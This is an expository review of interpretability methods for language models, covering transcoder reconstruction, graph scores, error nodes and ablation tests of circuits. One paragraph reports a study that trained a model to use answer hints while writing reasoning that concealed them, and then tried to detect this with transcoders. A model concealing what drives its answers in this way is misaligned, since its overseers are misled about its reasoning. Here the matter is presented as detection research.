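More recent transcoders for open models often have a linear skip connection, which makes the reconstruction

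ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x,

where x is the MLP's input and z the feature activations. Training can use W_skip for whatever part of the MLP is close to linear and leave the rest to the features. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), plain transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than sparse autoencoders, and the skip connection fixes this at no cost to interpretability scores. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, inserted both kinds of reconstruction into several models. In every case they studied, skip transcoders harmed the model's predictions less than sparse autoencoders did.

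Some of this gain comes from W_skip, which explains little because its output is not sparse and has no features to label. Researchers can trace influence through it because it is linear, but a lower error doesn't mean that the features account for correspondingly more of the MLP.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a large set of such tools for Google's Gemma 3 models. It includes transcoders with and without skip connections for every layer of models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest models. They also fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, with the loss

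L = (MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β).

MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction is inserted. The factor α rescales KL to the size of MSE, so β sets the relative weight of the two. Training on both terms pushes the dictionary to first reduce the errors that matter for the output, which training on MSE alone does not do.

Figures for open models are roughly in the range that Ameisen and colleagues report. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open library for training CLTs, reports an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, so 20 to 30 per cent remains unexplained. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that a skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, with 32 features active, left 15 per cent unexplained in one layer. The transcoder's release notes didn't state which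 activation function to use, and with an ordinary ReLU the unexplained share would have been 99 per cent. Running a reconstruction test before drawing a graph is a useful way to catch such mistakes.

The numbers of active features also aren't directly comparable, because the 88 for 18L are spread over 17 layers, about five per layer, while the 32 for Llama are all in a single layer.

### How much of a graph runs through features

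The most lenient tests leave the errors in the model and measure how much of the attribution graph depends on them. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, which they report for unpruned graphs unless they are studying pruning.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features. It was 0.60 for the graph constructed earlier.

The graph completeness score looks at one step at a time. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come directly from an error node, weighted by the node's influence. For the same graph, with the output itself given weight 1, the calculation is as follows:

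| Node | Weight | Share of input not from errors | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| output | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| total | 2.35 | | 1.95 |

The completeness score is 1.95 / 2.35 = 0.83. It is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. F2 gets 75 per cent of its input from F1, and completeness counts all of this as explained, although a fifth of F1's own input is error. The replacement score is based on whole paths back to the token, so the error in F1's input also lowers the explained share of everything F1 influences.

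The difference grows with the length of the path. Suppose a graph is a chain in which every node gets a fraction c of its input from the previous node and the rest from an error. Completeness is c for any chain length, while the replacement score is cⁿ for a chain of n links. With c = 0.8, a chain of four links has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.41.

Ameisen and colleagues compare a CLT and PLTs, each with 10 million features, on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone":

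| Substitute | Replacement score | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| PLTs | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Completeness is almost the same, at 0.80 for the CLT graph and 0.78 for the PLT graph, so a typical node in the PLT graph gets nearly as much of its input from features as one in the CLT graph. The gap in the replacement score, 0.61 versus 0.37, could come almost entirely from path length. In the simple chain, the CLT graph's two scores correspond to about 2.2 links and the PLT graph's to about 4.0. Real graphs branch, so this is only a rough check, but these lengths are close to the averages of 2.3 and 3.7 that Ameisen and colleagues found on their country-and-capital prompt.

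If the underlying model actually computes the result in several steps, the CLT gets a higher replacement score partly by leaving those steps out, so the higher score should count for less.

Over 260 prompts, moving from PLTs to a CLT improved the two scores more than any other change of method. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores mainly to compare methods and to flag prompts whose graphs are likely to be poor, and don't treat the scores as quantities to maximize.

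One reason for this restraint is that a graph can get a perfect score without being any easier to understand. If its nodes are all of the model's own neurons, it needs no error nodes, so its replacement score is 1.0. A score is therefore informative only alongside the number of active features.

Scores also depend on the prompt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested graphs on 300 conversations of two, four and six turns and found that replacement and completeness scores both rose with the length of the conversation. A lower reconstruction error does not always produce a better graph. In the same comparison, a nested dictionary, built to find features that apply to a whole turn, scored higher on both measures than an ordinary one, despite a slightly higher error per token (0.167 against 0.162).

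For these reasons, the replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 in *CLT-Forge* are hard to interpret. They are higher than the scores in the telephone example, even though its CLTs leave more variance unexplained than the one for 18L. The models and prompts differ, and either difference could explain the higher scores.

The definitions of these scores also vary. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, describe versions for Neuronpedia's subgraphs in which only features that a user has grouped count as explained. Any other feature lowers the score in the same way as an error node.

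### Transcoders against the model's own neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders, which only approximate the MLPs, with the original neurons. They made the neurons sparse by setting the weakly active ones to zero, and found that both CLTs and PLTs did substantially better than these neurons on all their metrics. Shabalin and Piotrowski revisited the comparison in October 2026 and got more mixed results.

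They kept only the most strongly active neurons at each layer and token, usually between 32 and 128. A neuron's positive and negative activations counted as separate units because they respond to different directions in the input. On Gemma 3 4B, the neurons left after this pruning at first had an unexplained variance above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output of each MLP. This brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but the unexplained variance remained substantially higher. Adding a skip connection and other correction terms reduced the unexplained variance but did not improve the KL divergence. The advantage in KL divergence also appeared in other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

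They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is not relevant to the model's behaviour. This seems right, but the comparison was not quite even. They trained the linear map partly on KL divergence, the measure on which neurons did better. Most open transcoders were trained only to reconstruct activations, and even in Gemma Scope 2 only a few had the fine-tuning described above. It would be useful to repeat the comparison with transcoders that had all received similar training.

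The graph scores gave a different ranking. When matched at 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons, but TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of their most active features, did not. The graph comparison used 30 prompts.

Neurons can therefore do worse on the replacement score but better when the replacement model is run. Despite its name, the replacement score does not involve running a replacement model. Shabalin and Piotrowski group it with measures of reconstruction and reserve "replacement" for tests that compare the outputs of the two complete models.

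### What happens when the model changes but the transcoder does not

None of these tests shows directly whether error nodes contain computation that the transcoder has missed. One could test this by adding a known piece of computation to a model, leaving the transcoder unchanged, and checking whether the error grows in the right place. Friedman and Song did something close to this in *Circuit-Diff* (September 2026).

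They used Gemma 2 2B and an open CLT with 426,000 features. With an editing method called MEMIT, they changed the weights of several early and middle MLPs so that the model gave a new answer to one factual question, such as completing a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Rome". They built attribution graphs before and after the edit using the same CLT, which was trained only on the unedited model.

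In 20 trials that each edited one fact, the replacement score on the edited prompt fell by a median of about 0.3, and the completeness score by about 0.06. Both scores also fell on paraphrases of the prompt. Neither score changed much on prompts about other subjects that had the original answer. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the replacement score was 0.49.

Friedman and Song attribute the gap between the two drops to error nodes absorbing what the CLT can no longer model. The constructed graph shows how this could happen. If the token's share of F1's input falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and the error supplies the rest, the replacement score halves from 0.60 to 0.30. Completeness falls only from 0.83 to 0.70, because the inputs to F2 and the output are unchanged. Completeness is an average over nodes, so in a real graph with hundreds of them, damage to a few early ones would lower it even less, but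 could still break most of the paths back to the prompt.

This is good evidence that the replacement score can detect missing computation, and that completeness can fail to reflect much of the damage. The evidence about the error nodes themselves is indirect because Friedman and Song infer the mechanism from two aggregate scores, as they acknowledge. They also tried to repair the CLT by training it further on the edited model's activations, but this did not restore the replacement score. The extra training used general wiki text and stopped after about 180,000 tokens, so it may have included almost no text about the edited fact.

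Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, tried to use such failures as a detector. They trained a version of Gemma 3 1B to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions while writing out reasoning that never mentioned the hints. They then applied CLTs from Gemma Scope 2, trained on the original model, and looked for where reconstruction had worsened. The change was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. But the part specific to the hints was only about a tenth of the total change, and they could not separate the use of hints from harmless changes in format. Poor reconstruction may therefore help locate a new computation in a model without identifying what is being computed.

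### Error nodes and "dark matter"

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from an output toward the prompt stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues call the missing part of the mechanism "dark matter". They attribute it partly to their dictionaries being too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent.

Their most striking example is a harmful request written in garbled text, which Haiku refused. The graph showed features related to refusal at the start of the reply. But almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the refusal couldn't be traced back to whatever the model had recognized in the request. They suggest that the CLT failed because the prompt was unlike most of the text it had trained on.

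If so, average scores on ordinary text are a poor guide to how well the method will work on unusual prompts. People who study attempts to get around a model's safeguards mostly look at unusual prompts.

Error nodes do not capture errors in feature labels. Both graph scores count a feature with the wrong label as fully explained, because they only record that a feature was there. Ameisen and colleagues consider the gap between their labels and what features really represent another major source of error, and say the labels are typically much too coarse.

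The error left after reconstruction contains more than noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They calculated the difference between each activation and its reconstruction for about 247,000 activations. They then fitted linear maps to predict the error from the activation and tested the predictions on held-out activations.

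A linear function of the activation accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length, depending on the model, layer and dictionary. The error vector itself was harder to predict, with a range of 15 to 72 per cent and typical values of about half. Sparse autoencoders tend to make all their activations a little too small, which a linear map could correct, but Engels and colleagues found that this did not explain the result. They suggest that the activations contain large linear subspaces, or sets of directions, that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn.

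A larger dictionary should be able to capture some of the error that a linear map could predict. But in the middle layers, the part that a linear map could not predict stayed roughly the same size as dictionaries became wider, with the number of active features held about constant. When Engels and colleagues trained new sparse autoencoders on this part alone, they got worse reconstructions and less interpretable features. They think it contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would capture.

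The nonlinear part of the error matters for the model's predictions, since inserting each part of the error into the model harmed them in proportion to that part's size. Choosing feature activations more carefully for each input shrank the nonlinear part only slightly. Predicting it from the outputs of sparse autoencoders in earlier layers reduced it more.

They also found that larger dictionaries mostly had trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. These experiments used sparse autoencoders, so the result may not hold for transcoders. If it does, a prompt whose graph has many error nodes will probably stay difficult when researchers train a larger transcoder. The linear part of the error may be less of a problem for skip transcoders, whose extra term can learn a linear map.

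### Why low error does not prove equal steps

Even without these errors, the transcoder might compute the MLP's output in a different way than the MLP does. For example, an MLP might add a vector v to its output in proportion to some quantity p in its input, while another quantity, q, equals p in every training text. A transcoder feature that adds v in proportion to q would have zero error on those texts. But if a researcher raised p without changing q, the MLP's output would change and the transcoder's would not.

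Ameisen and colleagues accept that even zero error on the training data would leave this possibility open. They hope to reduce the risk by training on varied text and making the CLT match every layer, not just the final output. Mathematical examples of exact but misleading reconstructions also exist for small networks with known mechanisms.

Their graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contain a likely case. The PLT graph has a path of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. Some of these activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph replaces the path with features in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers, so the mutual reinforcement disappears. If the model does work this way, the CLT gets the right activations but leaves out how the model produced them.

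Training based on reconstruction can also learn the wrong features when the right ones are available. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a test model in which every MLP output is a combination of a few vectors from a known set of 8,192. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features could represent that set exactly, but the average similarity between the true vectors and their closest learned matches was only 0.365 to 0.469, where 1 would be perfect. Transcoders did better in every configuration, which is some support for using them.

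For real models, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of MLPs and transcoders, which are matrices of derivatives describing how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Two Jacobians have a similarity of 1 if they are the same up to scale. In a late-middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. Features that closely copy a single neuron, with nearly the same input and output directions, reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. This comparison covers only tiny changes, and larger interventions might give different results.

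They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other, and these made up 13.7 per cent of feature activations. The layer may have far more than a million real features, with each transcoder finding a different selection, or many features may be arbitrary ways of dividing up the same output. In their TopK transcoders, most features that didn't copy a neuron had stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

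## Ablation tests of a circuit as a whole

Researchers tested circuits before they had transcoders. In the usual test, which needs no substitute model, they switch off parts of the original network to check whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary for a behaviour.

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Both versions of the test need a number m that measures the behaviour. For verb agreement, m could be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Let m(M) be its value for the full network, m(C) its value when only the circuit C works normally, and m(∅) its value when every part is ablated. Marks and colleagues define

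faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

They use mean ablation, so a fully ablated network still contains whatever the test sentences have in common, and m(∅) can be nonzero. Subtracting m(∅) gives a circuit credit only for what it does with the particular sentence.

For the converse test, they apply the same formula to the rest of the network, M∖C:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

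The name is confusing because a lower score is better. A score of 0 means that none of the behaviour remains once the circuit is removed.

Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the model with everything ablated scores 0.5. The circuit alone scores 3.3, and the model without the circuit scores 1.2. Then

faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

completeness = (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2.

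The two scores add up to 1 in this example, but they don't have to. In Wang and colleagues' toy network with two identical mechanisms, a circuit that contains one of them has a score of 1 for both faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness can also be greater than 1 if the parts outside the circuit work against the behaviour.

The converse test is more convincing when researchers also remove randomly chosen parts as a control, as Barez and colleagues recommend. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) included this control in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, a study of how Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, picks up a false rule of arithmetic. Given 16 examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, the model continued the pattern 86 per cent of the time. The researchers replaced the outputs of six attention heads with the outputs of the same heads on ordinary sums. Accuracy on the false rule fell to zero,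 while accuracy on standard addition was 100 per cent. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads had little effect. Since the model could still add, the six heads seem to be needed specifically for adding the extra 1.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, is stricter than the formula above. It requires that for every subset K of the circuit,

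m(C∖K) ≈ m(M∖K).

If K is the whole circuit, the test compares m(∅) with m(M∖C). The difference is the numerator of Marks and colleagues' completeness score, so their score covers only one of the many possible choices of K.

The other subsets can reveal errors that this one misses. In the example with the scores 4.0 and 3.3, suppose the circuit consists of a detector and a writer that uses the detector's output. The network also has a spare writer outside the circuit, which uses the same detector. Removing the whole circuit removes the detector, so the spare writer loses its input and the score falls to 1.2. But if a researcher removes only the circuit's writer, the full model might still score 3.6 because the spare writer still works, while the circuit alone might fall to 0.6. The gap of 3.0 shows that the circuit is missing something, although its completeness score of 0.2 looked good.

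A circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only test some of them and look for the ones most likely to fail.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed these criteria for a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The task is to name the indirect object of a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

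A simple method is enough for the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose implements this with 26 heads of seven kinds:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before.
- Previous token heads and induction heads supply the same information by a longer route, using the induction mechanism described earlier.
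- S-inhibition heads act at the end of the sentence. They take the information about the repeated name and change the queries of the name mover heads, so that these attend less to "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model hedge and avoid large losses when it is wrong.
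- Backup name mover heads do the work of the name movers if those are ablated.

They found the heads by path patching, working backward from the output. For each head, they ran the model on an original sentence but replaced the head's output along chosen paths with its output on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. If this greatly reduced the logit difference, those paths mattered. They started with direct paths to the logits, which led to the name movers, and then looked for the heads that influence the name movers' queries.

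"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests whether the name mover heads copy names. The test multiplies the vector at a name's position by the head's output–value matrix and converts the result into logits. For each of the three name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens in over 95 per cent of samples, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This kind of test supports the label given to a head, which ablating everything outside the circuit cannot do.

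The choice of average also needed care. In the test sentences, one name always occurs twice, so the average over those sentences would still carry the information that there is a duplicate. Wang and colleagues therefore used averages over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template. (The scores depend on such choices more generally.)

The circuit does most of the task on its own, using 1.1 per cent of all (head, token position) pairs. But a naive circuit that Wang and colleagues used for comparison was also faithful, so a good faithfulness score wasn't enough to choose between them. The 26-head circuit was significantly better than the naive one when judged by all three criteria. It still failed the hardest tests, which the researchers take as a sign of gaps in their understanding.

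To test minimality, Wang and colleagues count a part of the circuit as necessary if there is some set K of other parts such that removing the part along with K changes the circuit's score compared with removing K alone. A backup head might seem unnecessary if it were the only head removed, because it does little while the regular name movers are working. It can pass this test if K contains the name movers.

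The circuit's 26 attention heads are sufficient for the task only together with MLPs whose role the circuit doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads in their tests of the circuit, so all the MLPs kept running normally. The model still did well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first at once.

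Later work has turned criteria like these into statistical tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested whether six circuits from the literature preserve the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localized in them, and whether they are minimal.

### Why removing a needed part may change little

The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for an ablated part. This is a problem for any test that judges a part's importance by the effect of ablating it.

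Suppose that name movers contribute 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5, and backup heads contribute 0.1. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the backup heads' contribution rises to 1.5, so the logit difference falls only to 2.9. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the name movers contribute 0.6 rather than 2.0.

The ablated model gets the right answer partly by a route that the intact model hardly uses. Wang and colleagues call this a complication in the search for complete mechanisms, because ablating some components reveals a different structure. A component may therefore contribute to the intact model's answer even if ablating it has little effect. Measuring the component's direct contribution to the logits helps, because this excludes the response of the backup heads. Ablating several components together can also help, if the researcher has some idea which ones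 replace each other.

It's debatable whether a circuit should include backup heads. They are needed to predict what the model does after an intervention, but they add little to its prediction on an ordinary sentence, so an account of only that prediction could reasonably leave them out. Wang and colleagues include them because their completeness test more or less requires it.

### Searching for circuits automatically

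Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and several algorithms now do most of it. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts with a graph of whole attention heads and MLPs and tries to remove its edges one at a time, starting near the output. For each edge, it replaces what the edge carries with the value from a contrasting input. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge for good. This takes at least one run of the model per edge. Edge attribution patching, by Syed and colleagues, instead estimates the effects of all edges at once from gradients. The estimate for an activation a is

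change in m ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a_patch − a_clean),

where a_clean is the activation on the original input and a_patch the activation on the contrasting one. If these are 2.0 and 0.5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated change is 0.4 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −0.6. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every part of the network, and the algorithm keeps the parts with the largest estimates.

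The estimate assumes that m changes in a straight line between the two activations. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most features, but too low for those in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which measure the slope at several points between the two activations (ten in their case) instead of only at one end.

Automated search can still miss redundant mechanisms. If two mechanisms can each produce the behaviour, ACDC can delete the first one it tests because the other still works, but it must then keep the other. The resulting circuit is faithful but contains only one of them. A search can also pick parts that happen to do well on the sentences it used, so the final scores should come from different sentences.

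### Causal scrubbing

Mean ablation leaves the inside of a circuit alone, so a circuit can get a perfect score even if the researcher's account of what its parts do is completely wrong. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test, causal scrubbing, that also covers this account. An explanation implies which activations can be swapped without changing the behaviour, so causal scrubbing makes those swaps and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

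Take a made-up explanation of how a network chooses a verb. Part P records whether the subject is singular or plural, part Q uses only P's output to promote a verb form, and nothing else matters. The test on the sentence "The parents near the car" goes as follows:

1. Write the explanation as a small graph (subject number → verb form) and match its nodes to P and Q.
2. Start at the output and work backward. Since Q supposedly depends only on the subject's number, pick another sentence with a plural subject at random, such as "The dogs behind my house", and give Q the activation that P has on that sentence.
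3. For every part that the explanation calls irrelevant, use its activation on a sentence picked entirely at random, with a separate pick for each part.
4. Treat the inputs of P in the same way, and continue back to the tokens.
5. Repeat this with many random picks, and compare the network's average performance with its original performance.

Suppose P also recorded whether the subject is human, and Q used that information. Replacing "parents" with "dogs" could then change the output, and the explanation would fail. Mean ablation wouldn't detect this error because P and Q would keep their original activations.

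Causal scrubbing is also stricter than mean ablation about the parts outside the circuit. Suppose one of them outputs +1 when the noun nearest to the verb is plural and −1 when it is singular, and this pushes the network toward the matching verb. Its average output is about 0, so mean ablation removes its influence, and the circuit gives the right answer. Causal scrubbing sets the output to +1 or −1 at random, and the wrong value will sometimes change the verb, which shows that the part is relevant.

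Redwood Research developed the method and, in its series of posts *Causal Scrubbing*, applied it to induction in a small language model and to a model that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. In both cases it used the test to refine an explanation as well as to judge it.

An explanation can pass without being good. A vague explanation permits fewer swaps than a specific one, and an explanation in which every detail of every activation matters permits none, so it would pass without explaining anything. The score therefore has to be read together with how specific the explanation is.

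### Circuits made of features

Most later work on circuits of finer units has used mean ablation, which is easier to run. Marks and colleagues tested circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, a small open model, on four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents"). In others, a phrase or a relative clause separates them, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They found each circuit using pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and evaluated it on held-out sentences.

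Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 of what the paper calls neurons were needed to account for half of it. In the converse test, ablating just a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

The comparison favours features in one respect, because the feature circuits also contain error nodes, each of which can carry far more information than a single neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. They also excluded the first two layers from the faithfulness test, because components there mostly respond to specific words, and the held-out sentences contained different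 words.

The circuit they explain in detail has a faithfulness of only 0.21, much lower than these results might suggest, because they raised the threshold for including a node until there were few enough to label by hand. The roles of the 86 remaining nodes make sense together. Some features detect the number of the subject, and others detect the start of the relative clause and help move the number to its end. But about four fifths of the performance measured by the formula depends on parts that aren't in the diagram.

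They also used ablation to test whether their labels were good enough to act on. They trained a classifier to recognize people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then picked out features in the classifier's circuit that seemed irrelevant to profession, and the researchers ablated them. On balanced data, this raised the classifier's accuracy for profession from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. Its answers matched gender 54.0 per cent of the time, close to chance, down from 87.4 per cent. Some retraining raised accuracy for profession further, to 93.1 per cent. The labels can't have been badly wrong for this purpose, though the test doesn't require them to be precise.

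### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues argued that earlier work had underestimated neurons. For their comparison, Marks and colleagues had used coordinates of vectors such as the MLP's output, which the second matrix produces by mixing all the neurons together. There is little reason to expect a single coordinate of that mixture to mean anything.

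Arora and colleagues ran the same four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger open model. They selected nodes using 300 pairs of sentences per task and evaluated the circuits on 40 others, with the same formulas for faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

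Arora and colleagues closed this remaining gap by choosing neurons with a method called RelP instead of integrated gradients. RelP holds attention patterns, normalization and part of each neuron's nonlinearity fixed, then computes gradients through the rest. These simplifications affect only the choice of neurons, because the test itself runs the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also needed one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

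This is a strong result for a set of parts with no reconstruction error, and it fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's mixed results when comparing neurons with transcoders. But the tasks are simple and follow fixed templates, and the ablations apply to MLP neurons, so attention can still contribute without appearing in the circuit.

A list of important neurons also doesn't show how they influence each other. When Arora and colleagues tested edges, they began with the top 1,000 neurons and needed around 100,000 edges, too many for anyone to read, to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

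### Models trained to have small circuits

If circuits in ordinary models are too large to read, one could train models whose circuits are small. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to just a few others.

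They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a program. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance with everything else mean-ablated. They learned which parts to keep by gradient descent, with a penalty on the number of parts. The circuits were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. Ablating only the circuit severely impaired the model, so the circuits also passed the converse test.

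The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

Another circuit led to a prediction about inputs outside the original test. To decide whether to close one list bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to miss the second bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the full model makes this mistake, as do dense models of similar ability. I expect few accounts with the wrong mechanism would predict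 such an odd failure, so the successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than a high score on the original task.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are weaker than causal scrubbing, which requires that activations with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable and that any part outside the circuit can take any value it has in normal use. As a rough check of the first condition, they replaced each node's range of activations with just two values. This worked for some tasks, but by no means all. In early results, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. These models were trained specifically to have clean circuits, so circuits in ordinary models that have passed only mean ablation are probably even further from meeting both conditions.

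They nevertheless defend mean ablation as a reasonable compromise, because unnatural average values should harm performance much more often than they help, and so are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Mean ablation could still hide variation that the model depends on. The converse test reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train frontier models with this method.

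*Sparse Transformer*, the October 2026 testbed described earlier, limits activity instead of weights. Its five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. The test covers 16 prompts, and each circuit explains a single prediction. Faithfulness is the probability of the correct token with all neurons outside the circuit set to zero, divided by its original probability. Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit's neurons set to zero instead, so lower is again better. Neither score subtracts a baseline, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Marks and colleagues.

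Within a limit of 50 neurons, 15 of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median size at which they did so was 12 neurons. Completeness lagged behind, as these examples show:

| Predicted token | Neurons needed for faithfulness of 0.95 | Completeness at that size |
|---|---|---|
| oven | 14 | 0.055 |
| eat | 11 | 0.198 |
| read | 10 | 0.596 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.905 |

For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to give "mirror" 96 per cent of its original probability. Removing those three still leaves about 90 per cent, and removing a circuit of 20 neurons leaves 62.5 per cent. The model evidently has other ways to produce the same word, like the network with two identical mechanisms. Judged by faithfulness alone, the three neurons would have seemed a nearly perfect explanation.

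Removing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" at 99.8 per cent of its original value, while removing the 11 in the circuit cut it to about a fifth, so the small circuits for the other prompts are not just a result of the model being fragile. But the search chose neurons by their effect on the same prompt used for scoring, so the results don't show whether a circuit would still work if the story were worded differently.

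## How circuit scores depend on the test chosen

In Wang and colleagues' test, the indirect-object circuit recovers 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes to the procedure in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. With the same circuit and model, some versions gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit, and readers can learn little from it without knowing how the researchers obtained it.

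### The choices a tester makes

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into an ablation test:

- The units can be whole attention heads and MLPs, or something finer, such as neurons or features.
- The test can ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes its output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes only what one component sends to one other. (A still finer test ablates whole paths from input to output.)
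- The replacement value can be zero, random noise, an average, or the value from another input.
- The ablation can cover all token positions or only some.
- The researcher can run the original prompt and overwrite activations with those from an altered prompt, or run the altered prompt and restore the original activations.
- The ablation can apply to the circuit or to everything else.

Researchers also choose different output metrics, and have used logit differences, probabilities, accuracy and KL divergence. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

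Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do, so two valid tests can require different circuits. GPT-2 small must work out that a name should come next before it can pick the right one. Mean ablation with an average over sentences with other names preserves this information, so the circuit can leave out the parts that supply it. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include those parts.

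Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer that the Tracr compiler built from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge in the network carries only the positions of tokens, which are the same for every input. This edge is necessary under zero ablation, which removes the positions, but not under resample ablation, which puts the same positions back.

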